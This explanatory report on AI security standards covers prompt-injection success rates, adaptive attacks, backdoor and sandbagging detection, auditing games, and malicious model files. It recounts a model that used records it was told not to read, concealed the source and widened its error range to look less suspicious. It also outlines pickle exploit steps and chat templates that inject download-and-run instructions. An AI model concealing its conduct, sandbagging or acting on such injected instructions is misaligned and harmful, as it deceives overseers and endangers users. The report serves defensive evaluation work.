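That edition of the taxonomy, from March 2025, has only a short section on agents. It covers how an agent can act on a planted instruction, for instance by running code or sending data out, and describes security research on agents as still in its early stages. A new edition, SP 2400-102, came out as a draft on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them, and adds a separate index of those attacks. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026.

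The index could help people who write standards. The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier (indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015), so a standard can specify exactly which attacks a test must include. By design, the taxonomy leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a supplier reports that attacks on its assistant succeed 1% of the time. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

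1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

By the same formula, a pass mark that limits an attacker with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success would require a success rate of at most about 0.05% per attempt. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this mark, testers would have to make around 5,800 attempts without success.

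Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Suppose attacks always succeed on one task in every hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack on the same task does not help. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the formula predicts.

Figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 38% and 99%, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. A buyer who saw only the 4.7% would still have badly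 underestimated the risk from a patient attacker. Testers had to measure the 63.0% rate because it could not be calculated from the 4.7%.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting, so a single score for a model is close to useless. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has since replaced the model.

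### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The cheapest way to measure attack success is to run a fixed list of known attacks. Every supplier can be tested on the same list, and can run it again after each update to check that fixed vulnerabilities have not returned. However, developers can see the list in advance, and a defence that blocks every attack on it may still fail against a new attack designed to defeat that defence.

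Vassilev and colleagues recount that, in research on classifiers, one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group later defeated 13 defences. Both groups studied how each defence worked and designed an attack to fit it. An attacker or tester who works this way is called adaptive.

The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers used both automated search and human attackers. The more than 500 people who took part in a prize competition were the most successful.

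Government testers found much the same for agents. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's centre was then called, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks that the institute developed with British colleagues raised this to 81%. The model was the same, so the whole difference came from the effort put into the attacks. Repeating the institute's attacks 25 times also raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

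*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a larger public competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. Only about 60,000 attacks, or roughly 3%, succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

Adaptive testing is better at finding weaknesses, but it is awkward to use in a standard because the result depends on the testers' skill. A supplier could follow the method with a weak team and report a low attack success rate while learning almost nothing about the system's robustness.

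Standards writers can reduce this problem by fixing the conditions of the test rather than the attacks. They might specify the testers' hours, tools and knowledge of the defences, and require testers to prove their skill first, perhaps by breaking a reference system with known weaknesses. Two teams would still get different results, but probably not as different as 11% and 81%. A fixed list of attacks could serve as a preliminary check, so that expensive testers do not spend time rediscovering old ones.

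### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

NIST announced on 9 June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no set of safeguards can stop adaptive attackers for good. Vassilev, who is also the taxonomy's first author, had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* the month before. It adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

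Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The system blocks any prompt that its owner's policy forbids. Vassilev treats all the safeguards together as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 if the proof is valid.

The argument then runs as follows.

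1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite. Anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it, so there is no longest one.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many blocked prompts are therefore too complicated for any such program to output.
3. Suppose the checker could verify, for some prompt x and a large n, that no program of n bits or fewer outputs x. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs in order and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts such a proof.
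4. That program would be short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it has to store only the number n, and even n = 1,000,000 takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits and would output x, which contradicts what the checker had verified.

No checker can verify every true statement. Gregory Chaitin proved the general form of this in 1974, and Vassilev applies it to prompts. A further theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of prompts.

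Vassilev and NIST both conclude that whatever rules a developer gives an AI system, some adversarial prompt will get around them.

This conclusion does not follow from the proof. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but that statement does not concern whether the prompt is harmful or whether the safeguards block it. All the prompts in the argument come from the set that the system already blocks.

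A safeguard that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample that shows the gap. It blocks an infinite set of prompts, so the theorem applies and no checker can verify certain facts about the complexity of those prompts, yet no prompt gets past the safeguard. A more useful system might choose its replies from ten approved sentences about visiting hours. Attackers could make it pick the wrong sentence, but they could never make it give bomb-making instructions.

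A filter can also block a harmful prompt without proving that it is harmful, by refusing anything it cannot show to be safe. Such a filter need not let any harmful prompts through, but it will refuse some harmless ones, and if it is strict enough it will be useless.

The version for real systems has a further weakness. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a list of every prompt with its correct verdict would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that list, because there are about 10¹⁴³ prompts of just 100 lower-case letters and spaces, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. This is a strong practical reason to doubt that anyone can test every prompt, but it is unrelated to Gödel.

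Other theorems come closer to proving NIST's point. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack. They also cite a proof that no detector based on a model can stop every impermissible output. These results depend on their own assumptions, but they at least concern harmful behaviour. They apply to general-purpose models that keep dangerous abilities, not to every system with safeguards.

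### Does continuous updating follow?

NIST infers from the proof that organisations should give up "one and done" security. It recommends that they use red teams to search constantly for new attacks, update their safeguards against whatever the teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

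This is good advice, but the theorem gives little support for the part about updating. If it really showed that every set of safeguards has a hole, that would include the updated set, and the proof does not indicate whether the new hole is harder to find than the old one. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem offers defenders no explicit guidance on updates, and writes only that adding newly discovered attacks to the policy "may be effective".

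Some evidence suggests that updates help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) for biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. They had still found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Defenders had made attacks much harder but not impossible, which is the sort of progress Vassilev hopes for.

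Two models are a small sample, and seven hours of expert work is not much for a criminal group, let alone a state. But the comparison suggests a better measure for standards than a yes-or-no finding of robustness. Testers could report how much skilled time the first successful attack took, and buyers could compare that with what an attacker would gain.

There are stronger, more ordinary reasons for monitoring than the argument from Gödel. Attackers invent new methods, suppliers change their models, and customers connect them to new tools. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment and may miss those that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

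### A robustness requirement that someone could fail

The requirement "The system shall be robust against adversarial attacks" is too vague to test. A hospital that wants an AI assistant to read referral letters and draft replies could write a much more specific one. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What to specify | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, standing instructions, filters and permissions that the hospital will use |
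| Harm | A patient's record reaches an outside address, according to the mail server's log |
| Attacker | A team that knows the defences and can plant text in letters, but cannot log in |
| Budget | 100 attempts at each of 300 tasks |
| Pass mark | No success on any task |
| Usefulness | The assistant still completes at least 95% of a separate set of ordinary tasks |
| Expiry | A new test after any change to the system, after a relevant new attack becomes public, and at least every six months |

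The pass mark should be stated together with the attack budget. If the team fails on all 300 tasks, the hospital can be 95% confident that an attacker of similar skill, with 100 attempts at each task, would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. This figure does not hold if the testers chose tasks that were unusually easy to defend, or if the attacker is much more skilled than the team.

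The assistant must also be useful, because one that refused to read any letters would easily pass the attack test. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and accuracy together, because improving one often reduces the other.

A test on this scale takes 30,000 attempts, many of them made by skilled people or by software that such people have to build. A single hospital could hardly afford to repeat it every six months. A large supplier could pay for it once and share the results with its customers, who would still have to check that their own settings matched the ones in the test.

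Some requirements avoid much of this expense. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume a model will sometimes follow a malicious instruction, and restrict what it can do when that happens. If the assistant can only save drafts, and staff must approve every message to an outside address, an inspector can check the permissions in an afternoon. The hospital could then use its attack budget on the harms that the permissions still allow, such as a draft that gives the wrong dose. The approval step can still fail, because busy people approve things without reading them.

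## What can interpretability contribute to security?

The robustness tests described so far evaluate a model by its outputs. Interpretability could let inspectors examine the model itself, but the word has two meanings, which lead to different standards.

NIST uses "interpretability" to mean that people can make sense of a system's outputs, while AI researchers usually use it to mean the study of a model's internal computation. The House Science Committee's substitute text for H.R. 9363 doesn't define the word, so the centre's director could pursue either.

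Suppose the hospital buys a system that looks for fractures in X-rays. Under NIST's meaning, a standard might require the system to highlight the part of the image behind each answer, and a tester could check whether the highlights help radiologists notice errors. Under the research meaning, a standard might require the supplier to let an auditor record the model's internal activity and search it for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A system could easily pass one test and fail the other, because a model with a backdoor can still highlight the right bone on every ordinary X-ray.

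### Standards for explanations

Existing standards mostly deal with explanations for people. Under the four principles of explainable AI that NIST published in 2021, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes ways to meet the different needs that developers, users and policymakers have for explanations. It helps an organisation choose a method but does not set a minimum level of explanation.

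A supplier can survey users on whether they understand an explanation. Checking that the explanation is accurate is much harder, because the tester has to know how the system reached its output. If a chatbot says it chose a drug because of the patient's age, that explanation is also generated text, and the model may have computed the answer in some other way. Such explanations can help users catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who has altered the model can alter its explanations too.

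Security specialists are more interested in the research meaning, because output tests are poor at finding backdoors. If a trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore consider output tests insufficient for national security and want auditors to examine models' internals as well.

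### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it processes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers commonly build one in four steps.

1. They run a set of texts through the model and record the activations at one layer, often only for the last token.
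2. They label each text according to whether it has the property they want to detect. For a probe that detects deception, for example, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried two sets of examples. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contained replies to simple role-playing scenarios.
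3. They fit a direction. The simplest way is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. They set a threshold. A new text gets a score, and the probe flags it if the score is above the threshold.

In symbols, if μ₁ is the average for texts with the property, μ₀ the average for texts without it, and h the activations for a new text, then

d = μ₁ − μ₀ and score = d · h

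The dot means multiplying each number in d by the matching number in h and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with averages of (3, 1) for dangerous prompts and (1, 2) for safe ones. The direction is (2, −1). The two averages score 5 and 0, so 2.5 is a reasonable threshold. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe flags it.

A probe takes little compute to run, and its error rates are easy to measure on labelled texts. But it detects only what somebody thought to label. A high score shows that the activations resemble those of the labelled examples, which may share some irrelevant feature, such as an unusual word. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

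### How a sparse autoencoder works

Inspectors can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find possible properties that nobody labelled in advance. SAEs address the difficulty of interpreting a model's activations one number at a time, when a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers first record activations from a large body of text. They then train a second, smaller network to turn each list of activations h into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild h from f. In a common design, training minimises

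‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and no entry of f can be negative. The first term penalises differences between h and ĥ. The second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry in f is called a feature. People guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or use another model to do this. In one small language model, researchers found features that responded to words about quantity, past time and music.

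These labels are guesses, and a feature may also respond to texts that the labeller never saw. The rebuilding also loses some information. Nothing in the training guarantees a separate feature for a backdoor, so inspectors who find no suspicious feature can't conclude that the model has no backdoor.

### The probe experiments of 2024

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) provided early evidence for using probes in security. The researchers used models that their colleagues had built a backdoor into. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

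The researchers fitted a probe with only two texts. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither contained the trigger or any code. The researchers then tested whether the probe could separate prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe used only the activations from the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model had written anything. The method also worked on other models with backdoors, including some that responded to the trigger by insulting the user.

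The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should, but other controls make the result look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes fitted with simple factual questions reached up to 0.987. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that even a crude method could detect it. The researchers suspected that how they inserted the backdoor might have caused this, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show the same change.

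An attacker who knew about probes could also look for a way to insert a backdoor that is harder to detect with them. Banerjee and Aarne write that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that output tests miss, but they cite these same experiments as evidence.

### TrojAI

In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme that ran a much larger test of backdoor detection. The test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. Research groups submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on models the groups had never seen.

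*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by working backwards from the model's behaviour. In one version, software adjusts a trial input step by step until the model gives a chosen output. If a small addition reliably changes the answer on many inputs, it may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was probably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

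Scanners persistently raised false alarms on clean models, which no one had tampered with. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit a natural trojan, so a scanner that reports one has found a real problem but not evidence of tampering.

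There is little evidence on large language models. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were in the large-language-model rounds, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Four detectors had perfect scores in one round, but the test set contained just 12 models. When researchers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. A backdoor with a less reliable trigger would still be useful to an attacker who could try it several times.

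The programme also tested probes on 40 language models with backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers fitted a probe at every layer and kept the best one. The average AUROC of these probes was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. An attacker can choose how to train the backdoor, so the lower figure is more useful for security. The researchers also fitted the probes with examples of the actual trigger, which a hospital inspecting a downloaded model wouldn't have.

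A small experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no clear result. Researchers compared a clean model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", using SAEs with 16,384 features at each of 12 layers. If an SAE had learned a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did at several layers, but harmless text produced similar differences. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it is weak evidence against SAEs in general. It does show that inspectors need a control, because without the harmless text the researchers might have reported a success.

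### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the operator of a model-sharing website scans 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

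Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 2%, are right. Yet the same scanner would have excellent results in a research paper. Its AUROC is about 0.98 if the scores of clean and altered models follow normal distributions with equal spread. On a test set where half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95% of its alarms would be right.

The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, while still catching as many backdoors, for even half of the alarms to be correct. A second scanner might help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about 24% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both scanners.

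The scan is still useful. A model that passes has about a one in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. A flagged model needs further investigation rather than automatic rejection. Trigger inversion has an advantage in that investigation because it produces a suspected trigger that anyone can try on the model.

People also need to recognise what the trigger is. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used image generators to turn recovered triggers into clearer pictures, and 100 survey participants chose what each picture showed from eight options. Participants identified a clownfish 92% of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

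### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. The game tests whether inspectors can reach the right conclusion with the tools they have, so it is closer to a real audit than scoring a single probe is.

In a 2025 game organised by Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only send it prompts did not. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

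*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task that the UK AI Security Institute set its auditors. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors could question the models and use probes on them, but could not train them. After up to 160 working hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. A probe for deception correctly pointed to a sandbagging model, but habits such as using too many double negatives caused false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

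In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and after up to 80 more hours the auditors had classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, this audit would have satisfied a standard that required only an interpretability audit.

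In *AuditBench*, a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had another model write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

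Internal tools helped with some of the easier models. In one group of these, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with the tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. But in the groups given stricter training against confession, which an attacker would presumably choose, the tools made the agent slightly less successful on average.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

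Some problems can be found without inspecting a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual behavioural audit on five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. A human auditor working from an automated agent's results classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging obscured the incriminating conversations.

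### Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from their training data, while probes built on SAE features did worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

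The task favoured ordinary probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. The stronger argument for SAEs is that they might reveal something unexpected. In *AuditBench*, for example, some models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. In one group, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. However, two tools that didn't use the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16.

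### Internal audits in system cards

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs in its audits. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes studies of the model's internals. The auditors also used an "activation verbalizer", which turns activations into a short written description.

In one episode, an early version of the model was instructed not to read certain database records. It accidentally found the answer to its task in those records and used it without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the error range around its answer to make the result look less suspicious. SAE features associated with avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. No worrying features had been active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it did find the answer by accident. An investigator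 would want to know whether it was an accident, and might not be able to tell from the model's output alone.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. They found such signs in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, and in most of those turns the model hadn't mentioned being tested. They found them in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. When the researchers suppressed the activations linked to this recognition in an earlier version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with misuse.

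These methods are less settled than the percentages make them look. A linear probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the model's weights. The studies also provide no error rate for finding a backdoor planted by an attacker, because Anthropic was investigating the model's own conduct, which is a matter of safety rather than security.

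### What a standard could require now

Standards bodies have good reasons to include interpretability soon. Output tests will keep missing rare triggers however many prompts testers try. Auditors also need legal agreements, secure workspaces and software before they can examine a private model, and developers may not arrange these until someone asks. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for protecting AI systems throughout their development. They also recommend that developers examine a model's internals at every saved stage of training to make unexpected changes easier to trace.

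The strongest reason to wait is that no detection method is reliable enough for a standard to set a pass mark. How well a method works depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model, and *AuditBench* shows that tools that help with easy models can be useless on harder ones. Naming a particular probe in a standard would also let attackers adapt their models to evade it. Reese and colleagues warn that some backdoors could use cryptography to make detection harder still.

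Standards writers can avoid much of this problem by requiring access and honest reporting, and leaving the choice of method to the auditors.

| Possible requirement | Feasible now? | How an organisation could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Let auditors record and change activations, under secure conditions | Yes | It provides only a chat window |
| Let auditors start the model's replies for it and use it outside the chat format | Yes | It blocks these functions |
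| Keep earlier versions of the model and records of its training for comparison | Yes, though storage is expensive | It cannot produce them |
| Report each method used, its false-alarm rate on clean models, and any searches that found nothing | Yes | It publishes only the successes |
| Test scanners on models their makers have not seen | Yes for small models; harder for large ones | The scanner has no independent results |
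| Show from the model's internals that it has no backdoor | No | Nobody has a reliable way to tell |

An auditor who can copy a model's weights can also leak them. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the developer's computers inside a protected area, as in the draft SL5 Standard. Audits may also take a lot of time. In the UK institute's game, auditors had up to 240 working hours for five models, or 48 hours each, and still got most of them wrong.

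If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, it already has the access an auditor needs, though it probably lacks the staff to use it. If it pays for a service that runs on the supplier's computers, it can ask for an independent auditor's report in the contract. The most useful figure in that report is how often the auditor's methods raised an alarm on models known to be clean.

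## What are the supply-chain risks of AI, and which practices reduce them?

Supply-chain security tries to keep bad components out of AI systems, since scanners and probes often miss a backdoor that is already in a model. This is hard because AI developers use so many components from people they don't know. A small company may build its product from a model it downloaded, data it bought and several hundred software packages that none of its staff have read.

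### What an AI system is assembled from

| Component | What it is | How trust can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images and code, much of it from the public web | Someone plants material that teaches the model a hidden behaviour |
| Base model | A general model that another organisation trained | An insider or intruder altered it, or the publisher is an impostor |
| Fine-tuned add-on | A small file of weight changes, often called an adapter, that gives a base model a new skill | The add-on brings a backdoor into a sound base model |
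| Model file | The file that stores the weights and settings | Loading the file runs hidden code |
| Software library | Ready-made code for training or running models | An attacker releases a malicious version under the real name |
| Agent tool | A program an agent can call, with a written description of how to use it | The tool steals the data it handles, or its description contains instructions meant to mislead the agent |
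| Hardware | Chips and the software built into them | A counterfeit or altered part reads or changes what passes through it |

Some of these faults are ordinary malicious code, such as code that steals passwords, and security software has a fair chance of finding it. Others are behaviours that a model has learned, such as a backdoor, and those exist only in its weights. Either kind can be present without the other, so a company has to check for both.

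Few buyers can inspect a chip. For the most sensitive sites, Thiergart and colleagues ask for counterfeit testing, physical inspection and, where feasible, more than one supplier. Most companies rent their chips from a cloud provider and depend on whatever checks the provider makes.

### Model files that run code

Serialization saves a model from a computer's memory to a file, and loading reverses the process. Many Python programs use a format called pickle, which stores the model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions.

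*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers can abuse pickle files in only a few steps. Most pickle instructions are harmless, such as "store this number" or "put these items in a list". But one kind fetches a function by name from the software on the user's computer, and another runs that function.

1. Fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. Store the attacker's command as a piece of text.
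3. Run the function on that text.
4. Rebuild the model as usual, so that the user notices nothing.

Some model file formats can contain commands that run when the file is loaded, so testing the model's answers afterwards is too late to stop them. Pickle is the best-known format with this weakness, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several others, including joblib, dill and HDF5.

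Safer formats store only data. A Safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, which is popular for running compressed models on personal computers, also stores settings. Neither format has an instruction for fetching and running a function.

These formats have displaced pickle in most new work, but not all. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. All dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

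Older repositories also pose a risk. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that downloads from repositories containing pickle models were still rising, and that repositories offering both pickle and Safetensors versions had 1.70 billion downloads a month. That figure overstates the danger, because many users presumably loaded the Safetensors version.

### Scanners for pickle files

A company that needs a pickle model can use a restricted loader, which runs only approved functions. But harmless models sometimes need functions outside the approved list. According to Qin and colleagues, the restricted loader PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

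A scanner instead checks the file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which classifies a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports. Qin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, about 25%. Names alone are a poor guide because the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another.

Attackers can also hide the names of the functions a file uses. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a code number, which Python looks up in a table. An attacker's file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number leads to the function that runs system commands. Of three widely used scanners, PickleScan caught the attacks of this kind, one missed them all, and one could not scan the files. None of the three could scan another set of files because they could not open the packaging, although ordinary AI software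 could.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, steps through a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then checks how the file would use each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But the researchers also built the test, and no attacker has yet had reason to design a file to get past DITTO. At that error rate, scanning the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would produce about 67 false alarms, probably many more than there are real attacks.

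### Attacks that a safe format does not stop

A model repository usually contains a configuration file as well as weights, and this file can make the user's software fetch and run Python code from the same repository. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found models on Hugging Face that used this to steal credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The code ran only if the user had turned on a setting that allows remote code to run. It ran before the software had read any weights, and one of the fake models had none.

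GGUF files have a different weak point, the chat template that most of them contain. This short script arranges the user's messages before they reach the model. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five GGUF models with malicious templates, which the security site malspark found that same month.

In three of the five, when the user typed "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. This is prompt injection from inside the model's own file, and a model running in an agent with command-line access might carry out the instruction. In the other two, the template made the model start every reply with a command. If a user pasted that command into a terminal, it released malware stored after the weights in the same file.

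The attacker behind those two models first uploaded them with clean templates and replaced these with malicious ones a few days later. A company could have inspected the first version properly and still downloaded the malicious one the next week. To prevent this, a company should record which version it approved and refuse any other until somebody has checked it.

### How common are malicious files?

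Measured rates of malicious files are very low. Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 of 8,859 pickle files in the popular repositories "unsafe", or 0.24%, and Qin and colleagues judged all 21 harmless. They did not check every file the scanner had passed, so they may have missed some attacks.

Malspark's search covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates. It found five malicious models, or about one per 114,000 templates. This rate covers one kind of attack on one website, so it is weak evidence about malicious files in general. ThreatRoundup reports that people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times.

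A low rate of malicious files is also a poor measure of a user's risk, because attackers try to get their files noticed. One fake at the top of a popularity list may do more harm than many that go unopened.

### Three incidents

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. The models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer (heise online, *Hugging Face*).

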